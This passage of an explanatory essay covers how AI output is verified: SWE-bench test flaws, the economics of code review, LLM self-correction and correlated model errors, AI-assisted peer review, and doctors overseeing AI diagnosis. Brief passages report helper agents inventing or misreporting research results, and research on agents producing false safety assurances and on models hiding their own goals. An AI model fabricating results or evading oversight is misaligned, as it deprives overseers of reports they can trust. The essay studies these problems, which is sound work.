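where A is the work AI does and H is human effort. Both start at 1, so Y is also 1. If A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of AI work cannot raise it above 1.26. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how a large gain in one part of a job can produce a small gain overall.

Human effort here includes much more than review, such as deciding what to build and when to release it. AI tools may also lead people to write code that nobody needs. The study is therefore good evidence that faster coding does not remove the need for other work, but it doesn't measure how much of that work is checking.

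### What a software test can check

A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test of a shop's website might check that a 10% discount on a $50 order brings the total to $45. Once somebody has written a test, a computer can repeat it after every change with almost no extra work, so tests are good at catching changes that break working features.

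But a test covers only the cases its writer thought of. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. The discount test would also pass if the website charged the wrong amount in another currency, or if the code were so tangled that nobody could safely change it. If the shop meant to offer 15%, the test would pass every time even though the price was wrong.

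People can also write tests that reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard measure of AI coding ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before a human developer fixed it, and a program then runs tests the model has not seen. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

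OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the benchmark.

More than a third of the audited problems had tests that required details a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the human developer had chosen that wasn't in the description, so a working fix with a different name failed. Nearly a fifth had tests for functionality that wasn't in the description. In one case, the original developer had fixed three faults but the description covered only one, so a model could repair that fault and still fail.

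Some passes were misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that already contained the missing detail. The answers were on the public web, and every model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspect problems. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher read their findings and judged 200 of the problems broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspect problem separately, and their review found 249 broken.

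OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but it published specific examples that others can check. People had written and reviewed the tests that rejected correct solutions, as they had the wrong answers stored in FrontierMath. AI agents helped find the faults, but the engineers named overly weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

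### Code that passes the tests and still isn't good enough

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looks at the opposite error, code that passes tests but that a project would not want. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions from SWE-bench Verified and 47 of the human solutions that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

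The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR scored each model relative to that rate. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the original problem.

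Better tests could catch many of the last two kinds, because whether code works is a question of fact. Automatic tools can also enforce many conventions. Whether a solution is too clumsy to maintain depends partly on the preferences of the people who will work with it, and they can disagree. These maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes, all of which their own projects had previously accepted.

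METR does not claim that AI agents are incapable of passing review. The agents in its study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. These limits don't change the finding that a test score and a maintainer's approval measure different things.

### The economics of checking

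Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) develop a general theory of the shortage of reviewers in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls as computers and AI models improve, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. They call the resulting difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify the measurability gap.

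The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A short piece of code with an obvious result belongs in the first zone. If an agent rewrites a company's entire accounting system in an afternoon, that work may belong in the Runaway Risk Zone, because its mistakes might not appear until the end of the financial year. Catalini and colleagues expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow.

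In their model, the economy's capacity for measurable work is

Lₘ = Tₘ + sᵥ × Lₐ,

where Tₘ is the time people spend on such work, Lₐ is the amount of work AI agents could do, and sᵥ is the share of it that people can verify. The rest adds no productive capacity in the model and builds up as hidden risk.

Suppose a team has 60 hours a week for review and each change takes half an hour. It can review 120 changes a week. If developers submit 100, reviewers can read them all. If AI tools double that to 200, they can read only 60%, and at 400 only 30%. In general, the share they can review is

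hours available / (number of changes × hours per change),

up to a maximum of 100%.

Longer changes make the problem worse. The median change at He's company grew from 35 lines to 61. If review time grew in proportion, each review would take about 52 minutes, and the team could read only about 34% of the 200 changes.

### Whether checking has to take human time

Automation can also increase how much work a team can verify in the same hours. If tests and other tools handle the routine points and cut each review to 15 minutes, the team can read 240 changes, enough to cover all 200. Or it could let the safest half through on automatic checks alone and read the other 100 as carefully as before.

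Catalini and colleagues partly allow for this. They recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into something an expert can assess quickly. They also define human verification to exclude any check that somebody has turned into a measurement, so it covers only the checking that still needs a person. For example, they count a unit test, which checks one small part of a program, as ordinary work if a program can run it.

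The assumption that verification depends on human time is therefore partly true by definition. It is still unclear how much checking has to be done by people and whether that amount will shrink. SWE-bench suggests that it can be substantial, because maintainers saw faults that the tests missed, even when engineers had reviewed those tests. But software testing has developed largely by automating checks that people used to do, and the researchers who proposed the model expect AI to keep expanding what people can measure.

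The flat revert rates are also hard to reconcile with the model. By the end of the study, about a third of changes at He's company received no human review. If those changes had added nothing of value, developers should have undone or repaired many more of them. In the example of 200 changes, 80 go unread. If 95% of those are sound, 76 are useful and four are faulty. Whether the team should release them depends on how much harm the four would do, but treating all 80 as worthless is too pessimistic.

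Catalini and colleagues could reply that the damage is hidden, as their theory predicts. They may be right, since a few months of revert rates can't reveal a weakness that an attacker will find in three years. But if the damage never appeared in any measurement, researchers couldn't distinguish it from no damage. To test the theory, researchers would need evidence such as records of security failures or careful reviews of changes that nobody read at the time.

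Reviewing a random sample need not take longer as the amount of code grows. If experts examine 300 changes chosen at random and find no serious fault, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the changes contain one they would recognise. (If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) At half an hour each, the review takes 150 hours whether the company produces 10,000 changes or a million. But a rate just under 1% could mean nearly 10,000 faulty changes in a million, and the sample wouldn't show which ones they are. That may be acceptable for a photo-sharing app but not for pacemaker software.

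To review code, He's company relied mostly on AI, which isn't limited by how much time people have but may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

### Where future reviewers would come from

Verification also depends on skill. In the model, verification capacity is the time people spend checking multiplied by their accumulated experience. If reviewers' average experience halves, the same amount of checking takes twice as many hours.

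People gain much of that experience by doing routine work. A junior programmer who spends two years fixing small bugs learns how programs tend to fail and can later recognise a suspicious change. If companies give the small bugs to AI agents, they save money now but train fewer of the people they will need as reviewers. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the Missing Junior Loop. Each company has little reason to solve it, because the junior programmers it trains may leave for a competitor.

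As early evidence, they cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI was replacing work rather than assisting people with it. This fits the theory but doesn't test its most important step, that fewer juniors now will mean too few capable reviewers later. Whether there will be too few also depends on how much human review later systems will need.

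Companies could pay juniors to practise, as hospitals and law firms already do to some extent. Catalini and colleagues suggest using AI to create realistic exercises, so that people gain experience faster than they would from ordinary work. A programmer could, for example, look for faults deliberately put into a program. It is still unclear whether that teaches as much as being responsible for real software. Doctors may face a similar loss of skill.

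A second process in the theory works against the claim that people will always be needed. Experienced staff can write down what they know as rules, examples and tests, which companies then use to train AI systems. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse, because experts help create their own replacements. Unwritten practical knowledge is a reason for human checking only until it is written down, and companies have a strong incentive to record it.

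### Checks that are worth making and that nobody makes

People who say that humans must always check AI output usually mean that skipping the check would be unwise. But humans may still skip it, because a company can act rationally in forgoing a review even when the benefit to society would exceed the cost.

Suppose a review costs a company $50 in staff time, one change in 100 contains a serious fault, and reviewers catch half of these faults. Each review then has a 0.5% chance of preventing one. If a fault costs the company $4,000, a review saves it $20 on average, so skipping the review is cheaper. But if the same fault also costs customers $16,000, a review saves the company and its customers $100 on average, twice what it costs. The company still has no financial reason to do the review unless it has to compensate the customers.

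Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push many companies towards this choice, and they propose liability rules that would make companies pay for such harm. Even a company that wants careful review can lose it gradually. He's company officially measured merged changes, so a reviewer helped colleagues reach the target by approving ten changes without comment, but not by spending an hour finding a subtle fault. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

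## Language models that check language models

The software company that He and colleagues studied came to rely mostly on AI to review its code. An AI reviewer can replace a person only if it catches the mistakes of the model it checks.

Early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer and then answer again. On a sample of 200 school mathematics questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two, a net loss of 13 correct answers. GPT-3.5 lost little on the mathematics, but its accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions halved after one review, from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test look plausible, and asking the model to look for problems probably pushed it towards one of them.

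Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of those studies had used the stored answers to end the review as soon as the model was right, which prevented it from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. When they used the stored answers in the same way, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Even a model that guessed at random would improve if a program flagged each wrong answer.

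Suppose a model is right with probability p. A review repairs a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. The review helps only if

f × (1 − p) > s × p.

If a model is right 95% of the time and its review makes 2% of those right answers wrong, the review must correct more than 38% of the wrong answers to improve accuracy. A careless review therefore does the most damage to a model that was already accurate.

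### What has changed since 2023

Researchers now train models to correct themselves, often with verifiable rewards. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several such methods but notes that some leading models still struggled without outside feedback. A model trained to reason can also check some of its work before it answers, as Qwen2.5-7B did when it determined that a count of residents could not be negative.

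Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). The clearest gains came on SAT problems, which give a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and ask for values that satisfy all of them. Finding the values can take a long search, but checking them only requires going through the list. Having the models review their answers removed about 66% of the errors on average.

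The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, show how much depends on the task. The middle columns give shares of all questions:

| | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT problems | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8% | 9.9% | 6.8% | 31.9% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
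| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |

On the expert questions, the model changed more than three-quarters of its correct answers. Its accuracy still rose slightly, because it had so many wrong answers to change. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, the model replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns and scored worse.

Stav and colleagues used different tasks from Huang's, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better models. They also didn't compare a second look with taking more answers and voting. In Huang's experiments, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated mathematics problems over two rounds, producing nine responses per problem, and got 83.0% right. A vote among nine separate responses got 88.2%.

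### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one to begin with. One possible reason is that checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. Solving a Sudoku may take an hour, while checking a finished grid takes a minute. But for many factual claims, checking is no easier. Someone with no record of last year's rainfall in a distant town can't state the figure or tell whether another person's figure is right.

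Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference by having a model write 128 answers to each question and then judge them. Their generation-verification gap is

gap = accuracy of the answers the checker keeps − accuracy of all the answers.

If 40 of 100 answers are right, and the checker keeps 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, it keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The share of right answers rises from 40% to 64%, a gap of 24 percentage points. A checker that keeps the same percentage of right and wrong answers has a gap of zero, however few answers it keeps.

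On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap or a negative one. With some ways of checking, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used for pre-training. When one model wrote and another checked, a stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to detect. A checker may therefore become inadequate as the models it checks improve.

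The Sudoku result was less expected. Only the largest models gained from checking their own grids, even though the puzzles had just four rows, four columns and four blocks to inspect. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and only about 26% of the grids it kept after checking were right. A few lines of ordinary code would have sorted the grids perfectly. These were base models released by 2024, and current ones would probably do much better, but the experiment still shows that a particular model can be bad at checking a task that is easy to check in principle.

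Checking hardly helped on trivia questions. Qwen2-72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed that by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that asking a model to check adds almost nothing because it either saw the fact in training or didn't.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could recognise the right answer before they could supply it. The researchers then tested leading models on real records. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

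Suppose Alice and Bob remember different scores and Alice is right. If GPT-5.4's judgements of the two scores are independent, it accepts only Alice's with probability 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%, and only Bob's with probability 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. Having the model check both scores is more useful than asking it for the score directly, but a sports database would settle the disagreement.

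The two studies probably differ partly because of where the wrong answers came from. Song's models had to reject their own mistakes, which were already plausible enough for them to generate, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves.

With too little training data, models could neither state nor check a fact. Winning lottery numbers were the hardest of the records the researchers tested, and more reasoning did not close the gap between stating and checking. When the researchers retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model that checks a document could likewise approve a claim that is no longer true.

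### When two models make the same mistake

Using a different model as the checker helps less than it might seem, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks among the wrong options. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

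Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using the two most accurate models therefore doesn't reliably provide two independent checks.

Suppose a checker answers each question itself and approves any answer that matches its own. If it is also wrong on half of the questions the writer gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it approves 30% of the writer's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would approve about 17%. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated weaker models because it shared some of their mistakes, and it underrated stronger ones because it rejected correct answers to questions it had gotten wrong.

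Voting has the same problem. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 voting models was right, but counting votes could not identify which one.

The effect on a review process is easy to work out. Imagine 1,000 errors and two reviewers who each miss 10% of them. The first lets 100 through. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second misses 10% of those, and 10 errors survive, or 1% of the original total. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 50 survive, or 5%. Both reviewers are as accurate as before, but five times as many errors get past them. In general,

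errors that survive = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

A less accurate reviewer can then be the better choice. If the second reviewer misses 30% of all errors, but independently of the first, it lets 30 of the 100 errors through instead of 50.

This is a good argument for keeping a person in the process, even one who is less accurate than the model, as long as the person makes different mistakes. It supports using a calculator, a database search or a software test equally well. Two people who share a misconception are unlikely to catch it. Catalini and colleagues warn about shared blind spots when AI verifies AI, and the two agents that were ready to approve the illegal onion contract ran on the same model.

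### AI help for human reviewers

There is also decent evidence that people check AI output better with a model's help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people verify facts in AI output, which is already hard for them. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it displayed only search results and evidence, they relied on it more appropriately.

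The two-reviewer example suggests why this matters. A person who reads the evidence can still disagree with the assistant, but one who adopts its verdict is no longer a second reviewer and won't catch the errors it misses.

Jain and colleagues also combined AI ratings with human ones according to how confident the AI rater was, and the combination did better than either alone. A team could similarly keep the high-confidence AI ratings and send the rest to people. That would save a lot of human time, but it would miss any error the AI made with high confidence.

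AI research conferences have tried similar help on a large scale, because submissions have grown faster than the supply of experienced reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised study at the ICLR conference in which a system of language models checked people's reviews and commented on them. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, adopting 12,222 suggestions in total. Accepting a suggestion doesn't prove that it was right, but the reviewers were free to ignore it.

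The AAAI conference went further and gave each of 22,977 papers a labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 a paper. The system examined each paper in stages and could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. Participants who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in finding technical errors.

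They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and gave too much weight to minor issues. Among reviewers and the senior members who oversaw them, 46.6% agreed the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

The survey is better evidence that people found the reviews useful than that the reviews were correct. Answering was voluntary, everyone knew which review came from the AI, and the researchers had built the system themselves. Still, the answers are what one would expect if people and models miss different things, which is when a second reviewer helps most.

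### Agents that could not rescue their own research

None of these systems worked without people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to do nearly everything themselves. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

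The agents completed all the engineering. They fixed faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, but people stepped in to repair a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

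An AI agent that could see only the paper reviewed each draft, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the examples were hand-picked. But they listed the fatal problems among many small ones, a fault that people also found in the AAAI reviews. The writing agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a new approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

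So the failure came more from not working out what to do about the faults than from missing them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the AI reviewer's ability is hard to judge, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. Models checked each other well on a narrower task. The researchers found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported results, and the agent in charge caught all five. That agent could compare the reports with the actual results, but it had nothing similar to compare a research plan with.

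Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way, but neither experiment included the newer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

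Human judgements of research are unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two verdicts on the agents' papers are more trustworthy because the graders had spent months on the same questions and gave scores near the bottom of the scale. For a borderline paper, though, nobody has a dependable answer to test reviewers against, whether human or model.

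### Questions without a dependable test

Some questions are worse than borderline papers because human experts both disagree about them and tend to be wrong in the same direction. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can do it reliably even if they can't define a bus exactly. Judging what a set of experiments implies about a new kind of machine may be both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

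Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, take their main example from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers may want to know whether the next model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They can't safely release it and wait to see whether it causes harm, so they run indirect tests and have to judge how much the results mean. Some developers hope that AI agents will do much of this research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the agents could produce a convincing but false assurance of safety, even if none is trying to deceive anyone.

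Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice. If an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers can spot 80, successful training might eliminate those 80. The work would be much better, but reviewers would miss every remaining error. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't, so experienced reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent setting up a test of a model's honesty might choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

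Combining evidence brings back the problem of shared errors. Suppose ten studies each double the odds that a model is safe. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024 if they are independent, but they may provide no evidence of safety if they all depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Even if each study is carefully done, a reviewer who reads them one at a time might never notice the shared mistake.

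Science has often corrected mistakes that most experts shared. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this process needs time and room to make mistakes safely, whereas the first clear evidence of an error about a powerful AI system might be the harm it causes. Their paper offers an argument but no new experiment, so it doesn't establish how often such errors would occur. It identifies a kind of work in which requiring a person's approval would provide little protection, because the person also lacks a reliable test.

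When a task is hard for people to judge, developers could train agents on related tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, or they could break the hard judgement into smaller ones that people make more reliably. In a method called debate, for instance, two models argue until their disagreement comes down to a single point that a person can assess. Some of the smaller judgements would still be difficult, and somebody would have to combine them without counting the same evidence twice.

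Researchers can test such methods on questions that experts can answer and other people can't. If non-experts reach the experts' answers with AI help, the method has worked in that field. It is harder to find out whether it would still work on a question that no expert can answer, since there would be no answer to compare with.

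## Doctors who review AI advice, and laws that require human oversight

Many companies and laws rely on a person to make the final decision after an AI model gives advice. This safeguard helps only if the person's decisions are better than the model's advice alone. Medical researchers have tested this arrangement in randomised trials, where some doctors work with a model and others without one.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that later ones built on. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases came from real patients but had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against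 each, chose one and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is still possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Of the 50 doctors, 29 had never used a language model or used one less than once a month. GPT-4's score without a doctor came from only three attempts at each case, with a prompt the researchers had refined. Clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the relevant facts. Goh and colleagues therefore warned against taking the result as support for AI diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

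### Training and better tools

Later trials gave doctors more help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan where all the doctors had been trained to use language models. Among the 58 who finished, those with access to a model averaged 71.4%, and those without one averaged 42.6%.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment of a case, compared it with the doctor's and pointed out where the two differed. Doctors who could use the model from the start averaged 85%. Those who answered first and then revised their answers raised their average from 75% to 82%.

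| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |

The model clearly helped the doctors in the two later trials, but assisted doctors did not score higher than the model alone in any of the three. Everett and colleagues give two figures for the model, neither significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores. Newer models have also beaten doctors on written cases. According to the medical reference service epocrates, an April 2026 paper in *Science* reports that a model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians.

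AI advice helps doctors more with some tasks than others. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cites a trial of 92 doctors in which GPT-4 raised scores on managing patients' care by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. MedPage Today (2026) reports that in rheumatology, a model with European certification saved doctors time but did not make them more accurate.

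Doctors can also contribute information that a model lacks. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease, with or without help from AMIE, an experimental Google model. Specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. The trial didn't compare these assessments with AMIE's own, so it can't show that the cardiologists improved on the model, but they did correct some of its mistakes. For example, AMIE reported that two measurements of a patient's heart function contradicted each other and that one must be wrong. The patient's chart showed that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests. AMIE had not been given the test dates, and this particular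 error might disappear if a hospital supplied them.

### Results for patients

Patient outcomes matter more than scores on written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. All 103 clinical officers, who are health workers with a three-year diploma, used the same records software. For half of them, GPT-4o also checked their notes and flagged possible mistakes.

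Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans were better, which may have improved patients' health, but the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. An earlier study of almost the same tool at the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

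In the Kenyan trial, a panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert, its most serious warning. The panel rated 91.8% of the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians who received the advice followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were therefore to advice the panel rated safe and appropriate. In these cases, the clinicians seem to have blocked good advice more often than bad.

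Some AI alerts have helped patients survive. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI system read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients. Doctors still had to decide what to do after each warning.

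### How a final decision can lower accuracy

Suppose that an AI system diagnoses 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, a doctor diagnoses 750 correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 675 cases. Only the AI is right in 225, and only the doctor in 75. If the doctor sees the AI's answers and sides with it in 80% of these disagreements, whichever of them is right, the number of correct final diagnoses is

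675 + 0.8 × 225 + 0.2 × 75 = 870.

The doctor does much better than before but worse than the AI would have done alone. To improve on the AI's results, the doctor has to correct more errors than they introduce, as does a model that reviews its own answers. This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI diagnosed 980 cases correctly, there would be 15 cases where only the doctor was right and 245 where only the AI was.

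A large review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found this pattern well beyond medicine. It analysed 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' g, which divides the difference in averages by the typical spread in scores. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a g of −0.23 means a randomly chosen result from the combination would beat one from the better of the two alone about 44% of the time.

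Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two working alone is a demanding standard, since the combination can outperform the person and still do worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining them improved performance when people outperformed the AI, but reduced it when the AI outperformed people. MIT Sloan adds that combinations did better on tasks that involved creating content. Keeping a person involved may therefore help now but become harmful once the AI is better than that person at the same task.

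*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that updates itself as new experiments appear, puts the average at −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. AI agents find the papers, extract the results and combine them with minimal human involvement, so their mistakes could affect the estimate. The two reviews probably also share many experiments, so the newer one is weak independent confirmation. Still, it suggests that recent research has not reversed the earlier finding.

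### Automation bias

One reason a human check can fail is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

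Doctors who received the altered advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the altered advice did no harm in the three cases without errors, it lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that using the model was optional and that about 70% of participants used it.

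The trial shows that the course did not prevent the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial can't show whether the course reduced the problem, because all the participants had taken the course.

Sánchez also describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They told 27 radiologists that an AI system had suggested a category for each scan, although the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Twelve of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than in a real system, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

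An AI system can also mislead people when it misses something, which is when an independent human check would be most useful. In another small experiment, ten readers of breast scans were tested on cancers that an AI system had missed. They detected 71% of these cancers when they worked without the system, but only 39% when they could see that the system had not marked them.

People are no more gullible towards machines than towards human experts. The same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a program could not reliably tell which notes were by doctors who had received a model's assessments. This is some evidence against widespread copying in practice, but the trial did not test what the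 doctors would do if the model were wrong.

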